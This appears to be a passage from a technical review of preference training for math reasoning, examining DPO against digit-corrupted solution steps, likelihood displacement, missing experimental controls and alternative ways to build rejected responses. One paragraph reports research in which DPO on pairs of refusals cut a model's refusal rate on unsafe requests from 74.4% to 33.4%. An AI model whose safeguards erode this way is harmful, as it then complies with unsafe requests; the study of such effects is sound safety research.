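The tuning probably inflates the GSM8K result a little. Lahlou and colleagues chose β, the learning rate and the number of passes for DPO by comparing scores on the GSM8K test set itself, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly lucky. They also tuned supervised fine-tuning, the baseline, but on an older and smaller model, Falcon-7B, so the DPO settings may fit this test better than the baseline's settings do.

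The DPO model's gain on AQuA depends on the baseline. Three passes of supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered the AQuA score to 30.71%, while a single pass gave 33.46%. The DPO model answers 11 more questions correctly than the three-pass model, but only 4 more than the single-pass model. Some of the apparent transfer to AQuA may therefore be recovery from too much fine-tuning.

### Does the gain hold up in other settings?

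Lahlou and colleagues repeated the two stages with training solutions from AQuA, keeping the settings they had chosen for GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning left the AQuA score at the original model's 31.50%, and DPO raised it to 37.40%, a gain of 15 questions. On GSM8K, the score rose from 54.89% after fine-tuning to 57.70% after DPO, a gain of 37 problems. Each gain is about one and a half standard errors if the scores before and after DPO are treated as coming from separate sets of questions.

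DPO against corrupted digits beat supervised fine-tuning on both math tests with both sources of training data, which is better evidence than any single comparison. The four results are not independent, because they share test questions and a starting model, but four gains out of four would be unlikely if the method did nothing. The method most likely improves accuracy by a few percentage points. The abstract of *PORT* gives larger figures, 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, but these are relative gains over the original model, equal to 4.63 and 5.90 percentage points.

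A second starting model, Mistral-7B, gives weaker support. It solved 38.51% of the GSM8K problems before training, and every version that Lahlou and colleagues trained did better. But comparing those versions with the original model doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the fine-tuning before it.

#### Rejected steps from weaker models

Lahlou and colleagues also had weaker models write the rejected steps, but these steps can be correct. For the first step of the clips problem, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many, 24, in May. That step is correct, so it should not serve as a rejected response. A version of DPO designed for unreliable preferences did not help, so the researchers scrambled the digits of the model-written steps as well and found this essential for good results.

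| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original step, digits scrambled | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Gemma-2B-it, digits scrambled | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama-7B, digits scrambled | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Falcon2-11B after DPO, digits scrambled | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| One scrambled original and one scrambled Llama-7B step | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

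All of these steps have random digits, so the table provides little evidence about whether a model's natural mistakes make better rejected responses. It does show that random digits alone are not enough for a gain. With steps from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, GSM8K accuracy fell below that of the original Falcon2-11B, and with three such steps per correct one it fell further, to 51.40%. One possible reason is that Gemma's steps differ from the originals in wording as well as digits, so training can separate the two by style, whereas the program's edits change only the digits.

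#### Other training methods

The choice of training method matters about as much as the source of the errors. Lahlou and colleagues applied three alternatives to DPO to the same pairs of original and scrambled steps:

- Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. It reached 56.40% on GSM8K.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) treats each response separately as good or bad. It reached 54.59%, slightly below supervised fine-tuning.
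- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss and needs no reference model. It reached 55.42%, practically the same as supervised fine-tuning.

The ORPO result may reflect a model that barely changed, because its best learning rate was 10⁻⁸, 800 times lower than DPO's. In any case, three of the four methods produced little or no improvement from the same corrupted steps.

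DPO was also sensitive to a change unrelated to the errors. When Lahlou and colleagues put three worked examples before each training prompt, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning rose slightly, to 55.95%, but accuracy after DPO fell from 58.30% to 50.11%. That is 108 fewer problems solved, more than twice DPO's earlier gain. The drop is surprising because the test prompts also contained worked examples, five for each GSM8K problem. If the scrambled digits had simply taught the model better arithmetic, adding a few examples to the training prompts should not have erased the gain.

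#### Stronger models

Falcon2-11B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023) are small models that had a lot of room to improve on GSM8K. Current models have almost none. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists GSM8K among the benchmarks that researchers regard as saturated, with remaining errors they attribute to faulty labels. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on very large numbers of problems generated from grade-school templates, and all of them failed well under 1% of the time. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is smaller than Falcon2-11B, failed on about 6 problems in 10,000. A gain of three or four points from a starting score of 55% doesn't show how training against corrupted digits would affect such a model, and GSM8K could no longer measure the effect.

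### Which controls are missing?

Unlike the fine-tuned model, the DPO model was exposed to wrong digits and also had a fourth pass over the correct steps, this time only those that contain numbers. Lahlou and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is to give the fine-tuned model the same extra pass without any rejected steps.

A theoretical argument supports using this control. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses sets the main limit on what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected ones may matter little. When the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the ideal result of DPO is a model that reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, which is also the target of supervised fine-tuning on those responses. *PORT* differs from this case because a program wrote the rejected steps and β was 0.2, but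 the argument shows that a gain from DPO need not come from the errors.

Extra practice seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the evidence is indirect, and only the missing control could rule it out. Lahlou and colleagues tried one to five passes of supervised fine-tuning on Falcon-7B and settled on three, so a fourth pass probably did not help that model. DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, so it is not simply more practice on correct steps.

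A second control would use a program to change the name, object or month in a step and leave the numbers alone. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" could become "Peter sold 48/2 = 24 spoons in May". If DPO against these edited steps raised GSM8K accuracy as much as DPO against corrupted digits, the benefit could not come from learning which numbers are right. It might come from closer attention to the problem, or from some general effect of training on near-identical pairs. If accuracy did not change, there would be much stronger evidence that corrupting the digits causes the improvement.

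A later experiment shows why such a control is worth running. Misra and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on eight tiny examples in which every sum was false, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained it on GSM8K with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model solved 69.30% of the test problems when allowed two attempts at each. The score was 60.71% when the first stage used the full set of correct GSM8K solutions, 60.93% when it used eight correct sums, and 35.00% without a first stage.

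Training on false sums cannot have taught the model to add. Misra and colleagues conclude that the first stage teaches the form of an answer and that the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. Form is probably less important in *PORT*, where the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and saw worked examples in every test prompt. Even so, the result with false sums shows that when a score rises after training on numbers, the numbers themselves may not be the cause.

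Later researchers have mostly used altered numbers for other purposes. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, for example, used them to test whether a method could locate errors. No one appears to have repeated the DPO experiment with the missing controls.

### Does better solving mean better checking?

*PORT* did not test whether the model could judge a solution. A model can solve more problems because it makes fewer errors as it writes, without getting better at recognizing errors in a solution it is given. Lahlou and colleagues conclude that DPO against corrupted digits "instills reasoning skills", but their results cover only final answers. Testing whether the model can check solutions would require showing it correct and incorrect ones and counting how many of each it accepted.

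Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, measured both problem solving and error detection after DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions that the model had written itself, so the rejected responses were not perturbed solutions. The original and trained models each attempted 350 test problems and then judged whether each of their own answers was right. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6% after training, but the share of wrong answers that the model flagged fell from 67.8% (40 of 59) to 44.7% (21 of 47).

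The mistakes that remained after training may have been harder to flag, but that can explain only part of the fall. If the 12 errors that disappeared were all ones the original model had flagged, and the other 47 stayed the same, the model would have flagged 28 of 47, or 60%, well above 44.7%. The trained model also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct answers, 10.2% instead of 13.4%, so it had become more inclined to approve its answers whether or not they were right.

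Nikazad and Ramanujan also trained a separate copy of the model to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones. On 250 test problems, this copy rejected only 4.3% of its correct answers but caught only 46.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy at solving problems hardly changed, at 83.6%. The samples are small, and the model judged only final answers, not the reasoning steps. But in this experiment, the model that solved the most problems also caught the smallest share of its own mistakes, so a higher GSM8K score after digit corruption doesn't show that a model is better at checking answers.

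## Why can training on nearly identical pairs make the correct solution less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. This is likely to happen with perturbed solutions because the rejected response is almost a copy of the chosen one.

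### What the loss allows

Suppose that, after the first two steps of the pencil problem, the reference model writes the correct step 48 + 45 = 93 with probability 0.8. A program scrambles the digits and produces the rejected step 71 + 06 = 52, which the model would write one time in a million. The loss starts at 0.693, as it does for any pair, because DPO compares each response's probability only with its own starting value. The starting loss would be the same if the rejected step had a probability of 0.1.

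Now suppose training makes the rejected step 10,000 times less likely and halves the probability of the correct one. With $\beta = 0.2$:

$$0.2 \times \left[ \ln \frac{0.4}{0.8} - \ln \frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-6}} \right] = 0.2 \times (-0.69 + 9.21) = 1.70, \qquad -\ln \sigma(1.70) = 0.167$$

The loss has dropped by three quarters, but the model now writes the correct step 40% of the time instead of 80%. The other 60% of the time, it writes steps that appear in neither response, such as 48 + 45 = 83. The mistake in the rejected response has become less likely, but the model almost never made it before training. If the correct step had stayed at 80%, the loss would be 0.147, so halving its probability raises the loss by only 0.02.

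### What happens when one token differs

The example shows what the loss permits. Whether training goes that way depends on the gradient. For one pair, gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta c \,\big[ \nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x) \big], \qquad c = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The factor $c$ starts at one half and shrinks as the two responses separate. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so we can examine each position on its own. If each number is one token, the two responses in the unpropagated pencil pair differ at only one position, the result of S1 (48 or 58).

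**Before the edit**, the shared tokens cancel out of the gradient, just as they do in the loss.

**At the edit**, the context is still the same, but one response continues with 48 and the other with 58. The model gives every possible token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens, so

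$$\log p(48) - \log p(58) = z_{48} - z_{58}.$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore +1 for 48, −1 for 58 and 0 for every other token. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ changes $\log p(48)$ by about $\varepsilon\,[1 - p(48) + p(58)]$, which is never negative, so DPO works as intended at this position.

**After the edit**, the tokens are the same again, but the contexts differ by one number. The first number in S3, for example, is 48 in both responses. Suppose the model gives 48 a probability of 0.9 and 58 a probability of 0.1 after the correct S1. After the altered S1, it gives 48 a probability of 0.3 and 58 a probability of 0.7, because 58 is now the number to carry forward. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so DPO pushes the logit of 48 up by 0.1 in the correct context and down by 0.7 in the altered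 one.

If the model could treat the two contexts separately, both pushes would be harmless. But the same parameters produce the logits in both. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the change made for the altered context carries over to the correct one, the net push on 48 in the correct context is

$$0.1 - 0.7\,\kappa,$$

which is negative if $\kappa$ is more than one seventh. Training then makes the right number less likely after a right first step. The upward push is weak because the model was already confident there, and the downward push is strong because 48 looks out of place after 58.

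The model's last layer multiplies a vector that summarizes the context, called the hidden state, by a matrix to get the logits. For this layer, $\kappa = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle / \lVert h_w \rVert^2$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for the correct and altered contexts. Two contexts that differ in one digit will usually have similar hidden states, which puts $\kappa$ near 1. Hidden states tend to have a positive inner product even when the responses are quite different. Razin and colleagues found this for over 99% of the pairs they compared in Llama-3-8B on ordinary chat data.

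Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove the same three-part pattern for the case where changes carry over fully. They assume that the correct context makes each shared later token at least as likely as the altered context does. Every shared token after the edit then loses probability or at best stays level, so a longer shared ending means a larger total loss. For whole responses they derive a general condition: a small DPO step raises the chosen response only if

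$$\big\langle \nabla \log p(y_w \mid x),\, \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x) \big\rangle \le \lVert \nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) \rVert^2 .$$

They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, a tiny early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. The chosen response became more likely only when both responses were a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when they continued with a longer phrase. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

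Single-step pairs limit the problem because the responses end soon after the edit. If only the result changes and nothing follows it, the two responses share no text after the edit. A step written as a sentence still ends with a few shared words, such as "clips in May". Lahlou and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy from single-step pairs, which is consistent with this explanation.

Carrying the error forward should also help. S3 in the propagated solution starts with 58 instead of 48, so training makes 58 less likely in the altered context, and any effect on the correct context favours 48, the right number. Training still pushes shared tokens such as "+ 45" up in the correct solution and down in the propagated one. This prediction follows from the derivation, but no one seems to have tested it on math solutions.

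### Why a single changed token can still do harm

The derivation at the edit held the hidden state fixed. Training also changes the hidden state, and then even a one-token preferred response can lose probability. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" became more likely.

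They explain this by the geometry of the tokens' output vectors. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If the two vectors are similar, their difference may have little to do with the chosen token, and a third token's logit may rise more than the chosen token's.

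Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In the pencil problem, a shift from 4 × 12 = 48 to 12 × 4 = 48 would be benign, but a shift to 4 × 12 = 46 would not. Numbers such as 48 and 58 could plausibly have similar output vectors, but these experiments used words.

Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In most pairs both answers were refusals, so training lowered the likelihood of one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

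### Evidence from mathematics and from small edits

On math problems, the clearest measurements come from solutions that models wrote themselves. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely, especially if the model had first learned to imitate them. Adding a term that rewards the probability of the chosen solution made those solutions more likely and raised accuracy after one round from 61.8% to 73.1%. Imitating the chosen solutions without any rejected ones gave 65.2%, so the added term alone does not account for the 73.1%.

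*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives log-probabilities from a similar comparison. At the same point in training, the chosen responses averaged −126 with the extra term and −166 without it, while the rejected responses averaged −222 with it and −350 without it. Plain DPO, which lacks the term, therefore produced a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses (184 instead of 96) but left the correct responses far less likely.

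These pairs differ in many places. The suspicion that small edits make displacement worse goes back to *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024). According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* found that chosen responses became less likely under DPO when the two responses in each pair had a small edit distance between them.

Razin and colleagues checked that explanation on a large set of chat responses and found that edit distance predicted displacement poorly. A score based on hidden states ranked the training subsets perfectly. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

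$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 ,$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall. This does not clear perturbed solutions. When two responses differ in one digit, the sums are almost equal and the score is close to zero, while a much longer rejected response can score far higher. But the score leaves out the token probabilities that appear in the full theory, and in the pencil example those probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, are what make the downward push so much stronger.

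The closest test on programmed edits comes from outside mathematics. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (*TAB-PO*, 2026) trained models to extract labelled records from text. They made most of the rejected outputs by changing, adding or removing a record in a correct output, guided by the model's frequent confusions, and took the rest from experts. The table shows the models' F1 scores, out of 100, for labelling clinical communication. DPO-Positive is Pal and colleagues' modified loss, and TAB-PO adds a reward for chosen tokens that the model considers unlikely.

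| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.40 | 68.30 | 69.78 | 78.76 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 75.12 | 74.80 | 74.89 | 80.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.39 | 75.69 | 75.84 | 81.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79.10 | 79.35 | 79.43 | 82.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.69 | 79.06 | 79.11 | 82.26 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 83.69 | 83.40 | 83.63 | 84.97 |

Four of the six models did worse after plain DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The drop was largest in the smallest model, but the 14-billion-parameter model improved, so DPO doesn't always fail when the paired solutions differ only by small edits.

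There is also a good argument for small edits. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that two responses usually differ in many irrelevant ways, and that a minimal contrast makes the relevant difference clearer. *DCRM* (2025) similarly proposes that training works best when a large share of the differences are useful.

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, found some support for this in dialogues for autistic children, where they wanted models to stop affirming a child's mistakes. All five training methods they compared did better, by 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points, when the pairs were built with minimal edits. Under plain DPO, the share of good responses rose from 84.07% to 86.81%. But small edits can also be riskier, since plain DPO made the model repeat itself more and changed its probabilities for the shared tokens more than their own method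 did.

Randomly scrambled digits may add to the risk because they are improbable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyzes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. It finds in theory that training lowers the probability of correct answers more when the wrong answers are improbable or resemble the correct ones. A correct step with random digits has both properties. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces unstable DPO training to rejected responses that are too easy to dismiss.

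### Remedies

#### Rewarding the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to add $-\alpha \log p(y_w \mid x)$, often divided by the length of the response, to the DPO loss. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, so it directly trains the model to make that response more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows from the gradients that the added term doesn't weaken DPO's training against the rejected response.

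The extra term matters most late in training. Pang, Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, and divided the extra term by the solution's length. For a 100-token solution, the DPO gradient starts with a weight of $\beta c = 0.05$, while the extra term's weight is only 0.01. The weights become equal once the pair has separated enough for $c$ to fall to 0.1, and after that the extra term has more weight. Xu and colleagues apply such a term only when the model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does, and it raised their math scores by about 0.3 points.

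#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive puts a similar safeguard inside the DPO loss. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, write it out as follows, here in the notation used for DPO above:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -m(y_w))\,\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The last term is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and becomes a penalty when it is less likely. In the earlier loss example, with $\lambda = 5$, halving the probability of the correct step raises the loss from 0.147 to 0.31, whereas plain DPO raises it only to 0.167. The penalty also multiplies the upward push on the chosen response by $1 + \lambda$. In the pencil example, the net push on 48 becomes $0.6 - 0.7\kappa$, so 48 loses probability only if more than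 six sevenths of the change carries over.

The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. Under plain DPO, halving the likelihood of the rejected response offsets halving the likelihood of the chosen one. With $\lambda = 5$, the rejected response must become 64 times less likely to offset the same drop, but steps with digits scrambled by a program can easily become that unlikely.

Results with DPO-Positive are mixed. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs of summaries, DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen summaries, while plain DPO lowered it. But in the table above, DPO-Positive beats plain DPO by less than 0.25 points for five of the six models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat responses, Pang, Zhu and colleagues measured a length-adjusted win rate of 4.53% for DPO-Positive, 4.25% for DPO with a likelihood term, and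 9.37% for plain DPO. Keeping the chosen response's probability high may be less useful in chat, where that response is often just the better of two imperfect answers, than in math, where it is a correct worked solution.

#### Concentrating on the edited tokens

The derivation suggests leaving the shared tokens after the edit out of the loss, because these tokens can make the correct solution less likely. Training then only raises the probability of 48 and lowers that of 58 at the edit. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) instead masks the tokens before the point where two reasoning paths diverge. In plain DPO those tokens already cancel, so masking them should change nothing.

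Lai, Lai and colleagues keep the shared tokens but halve their weight in the rejected response and double the weight of the edited tokens there. The chosen response keeps its normal weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave 92.31% good responses, compared with 86.81% for plain DPO. Removing the shared tokens from both responses worked less well, which they attribute to the loss of a stabilizing context.

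The arithmetic suggests a more specific reason, which is that the method includes an implicit likelihood term. If shared tokens count fully in the chosen response and half in the rejected one, those before the edit no longer cancel, and half of their upward push remains. After the edit, the net push on 48 in the pencil example becomes $0.1 - 0.35\kappa$, so the carry-over can be twice as large as under plain DPO before the push turns negative. Removing the shared tokens from both responses also removes this upward push. The success of TAB-PO fits the same explanation, since its extra term directly rewards low-probability chosen tokens.

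#### Other approaches

Razin and colleagues got better results from filtering the data than from adding a likelihood term to the loss. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and the model trained on these refused more unsafe requests than before. Filtering out similar pairs makes little sense for perturbed solutions, which are designed to be similar to the correct ones.

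Other papers make larger changes to the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's underlying measure of distance from the reference model. This reduced displacement in the paper's experiments, which were mostly on one model and one dataset. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's failure to account for responses outside the pair, and adds a term to correct this. That explanation fits the first example above, where the lost probability went to steps in neither response.

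Another option is to drop the rejected response. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) has an editor correct the span where a model's reasoning went wrong, and trains the model to produce the corrected span. This avoids pushing down the probability of the correct text, but it also doesn't explicitly lower the probability of the error. The paper leaves a systematic comparison with DPO on the same edits to future work.

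## Are random edits worse rejected responses than plausible mistakes?

Suppose a model has finished the first two steps of the pencil problem, and we want a wrong version of the third. A program that scrambles digits might produce 71 + 06 = 52, which the model would almost never write. An edit designed to imitate a common slip might produce 48 + 45 = 83, the result of forgetting to carry the one. The model's own failed attempts might include 48 + 15 = 63, where it mistakes 15 for the number of pens.

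In theory, that makes the scrambled line the least useful of the three. The differences are smaller in experiments than in theory, and having the error in one known place seems to matter at least as much as the kind of error.

### Why a likely mistake should teach more

Suppose the model is about to write the result of 48 + 45. It gives 93 a probability of 80%, 83 a probability of 15%, and all other numbers together 5%. One training pair rejects 83, and another rejects 52, which has a probability of one in a million. In both cases, let training raise the logit of 93 by 1 and lower the logit of the rejected number by 1. The probabilities become:

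| | Correct result, 93 | Likely mistake, 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% |
| After rejecting 52 | 91.6% | 6.3% |
| After rejecting 83 | 95.4% | 2.4% |

Rejecting 52 still helps, because raising the logit for 93 takes probability from every alternative, including 83. But supervised fine-tuning does the same without a rejected response. Lowering the logit for 52 achieves nothing, since the model was not going to write it. The DPO loss doesn't show this difference, because with $\beta = 0.2$ it falls from 0.693 to 0.513 whether the rejected answer is 52 or 83. The gap between the chosen and rejected logits grows by 2 either way.

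The example treats the logits as independent, which they are not. Improbable rejected steps may also make the correct step less likely, as the earlier analysis of likelihood displacement suggested. The argument concerns which mistake the response contains, so 83 would work equally well whether a program or the model wrote it.

### Edits that a model makes to its own steps

In their RISE method, Xu and colleagues prompt a model to make small, designed edits to its own correct steps. Their prompts cover five kinds of error they had seen in the models' solutions: wrong calculations, wrong substitutions of a value or symbol, omitted terms, terms in the wrong order, and wrong operators.

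They chose the model itself as the editor because it may recognize the tokens where it is most likely to go wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test whether another model or a program would work as well. A model that writes 83 when told to spoil a step may not write 83 when trying to solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues trained on about 4,500 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect complete solution sampled from the model. They added one edited step per problem for Qwen2-7B and three for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained each model on only one kind of pair. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

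| Training pairs | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

For Qwen2-7B, this is a nearly fair comparison between designed edits and the model's own sampled mistakes, with one pair per problem in each version. The two versions performed about the same, differing by only 5 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. The model trained on both kinds solved 85 more problems than the one trained on sampled mistakes alone, but it also had twice as many training pairs.

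In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the correct solutions alone, and it scored 87.8% on GSM8K and 59.1% on MATH. This fine-tuning accounted for 6.9 of the 7.7 points that the full method gained on MATH, and it beat training on either kind of pair alone. The tie between edited and sampled errors is therefore harder to interpret, because neither may have contributed much.

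The full RISE method did outperform plain fine-tuning outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, fine-tuning lowered the score from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, fine-tuning lowered the score from 21.5% to 12.5%, while RISE raised it to 23.2%. These results don't show that the model learned anything from the errors themselves, because DPO also ties the model to a reference copy, which plain fine-tuning does not.

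The choice of errors made little difference. When the prompt asked for an error without naming a type, Qwen2-7B reached 59.7% on MATH, solving 10 fewer problems than with the designed prompts. A random mix of error types did best, at 59.9%. Accuracy was 59.0% when calculation errors dominated the mix, 58.7% when omitted terms did, and 58.6% when substitutions did.

Adding more edited steps per problem lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B did best with three edited steps per problem, perhaps because its solutions are about three steps longer. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, adding edited steps to sampled pairs raised the MATH score from 75.00% to 75.06%, a gain of three problems.

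RISE also did not improve results on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Qwen2-72B solved 4 and Llama-3.1-70B solved 7, both before and after training. Xu and colleagues explain that models fail these problems for reasons other than small slips. That may be right, but a test this small could not detect a gain of a point or two.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, also build rejected responses from common types of error. They are concerned that sampled good and bad responses can become too similar in quality, so they amplify the errors to make the bad ones clearly worse. RISE, by contrast, is designed to produce pairs that differ as little as possible.

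### Errors from the model's own attempts

A wrong solution that the model wrote itself is plausible by construction, but it usually differs from the correct solution in many places. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that these differences can cancel the benefit of plausibility. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled wrong solutions from the fine-tuned models. The models did no better after ordinary DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions than after fine-tuning alone.

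#### Finding the step that did the damage

Setlur and colleagues got much better results by first locating the harmful step. For each step $i$ they define

$$Q_i = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1 \text{ to } i), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

$Q_i$ is the chance that the model succeeds after step $i$, and the advantage $A_i$ is how much that step changed the chance. Suppose the model reaches 73 in 80% of its attempts after the first two pencil steps. If it then writes 48 + 45 = 93, the chance rises to 95%, so the advantage is 0.15. If it writes 48 + 15 = 63, the chance drops to 5%, so the advantage is −0.75.

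Setlur and colleagues sampled several completions from each step of a wrong solution to estimate $Q_i$, counting a success if any of five attempts was right. They cut the solution off after the first step with the lowest value, the decisive mistake, so later steps don't enter the loss. The shortened solution became the rejected response, and a complete correct solution became the chosen one.

They also proved a link to reinforcement learning. Under certain conditions, DPO has the same ideal result as maximizing

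$$\sum_i \exp(A_i / \beta)\, \log p(\text{step}_i \mid \text{problem and earlier steps})$$

over solutions sampled from the fine-tuned model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a weight of 1. The correct step above has a weight of 4.5, and the wrong one has a weight of about 0.0006. The model therefore learns to write the steps that matter for success and gets almost no encouragement to repeat the harmful ones.

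The proof requires, among other conditions, that the rejected step is sampled from the fine-tuned model and that both responses share the steps before it. A perturbed solution meets the second condition but usually not the first. The proof doesn't cover pairs that fail the first condition, though DPO can still work on them.

#### What "eightfold" means

Training against these located errors matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. The model's own correct solutions accounted for a factor of two in that eightfold gain, which leaves a factor of about four for the wrong ones.

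The gain in accuracy is smaller than "eightfold" suggests, because the error rate falls slowly as data grows. Setlur and colleagues estimate that it scales with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. At those rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also requires generating many extra completions for every wrong solution.

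Another experiment, by Setlur and colleagues, gives the best evidence that a model's own errors carry information about its habits. They trained a model on solutions that reached the right answer but included misleading steps they had inserted. The model learned to write such steps and solved fewer problems than before. Training it against its own failures then raised accuracy by more than 6%. Rejected responses made by scrambling digits would carry no information about this habit.

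The approach can fail if the model has trained too long on correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues showed this on a small path-finding task, where wrong answers helped models that had trained briefly or stopped at the best point, but not one that had memorized its training data. The memorized answers made the crucial step look safe, so the estimates no longer distinguished it from other steps.

#### Sampling an error from a chosen point

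*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler way to limit where the error can be. It keeps the steps of a correct solution up to a random point, then has the model continue from there until it produces a wrong final answer. To make errors more common, it raises the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, from 1.1 to 1.4, adding 0.05 with each step.

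The limit exists because high temperatures raise the probability of absurd errors proportionally more than that of plausible ones. If the model chooses between a right token at 90% and a wrong one at 10%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the wrong one to 17%. A token with a probability of one in a million becomes about 50 times as likely. Lu, Zhou and colleagues found that a constant high temperature could produce garbled text, which contains no useful mistake to learn from.

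They mixed the new pairs with ordinary sampled ones and compared the result with DPO on about the same number of ordinary pairs:

| Starting model | DPO, GSM8K | Step-Controlled DPO, GSM8K | DPO, MATH | Step-Controlled DPO, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Lu, Zhou and colleagues | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
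| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

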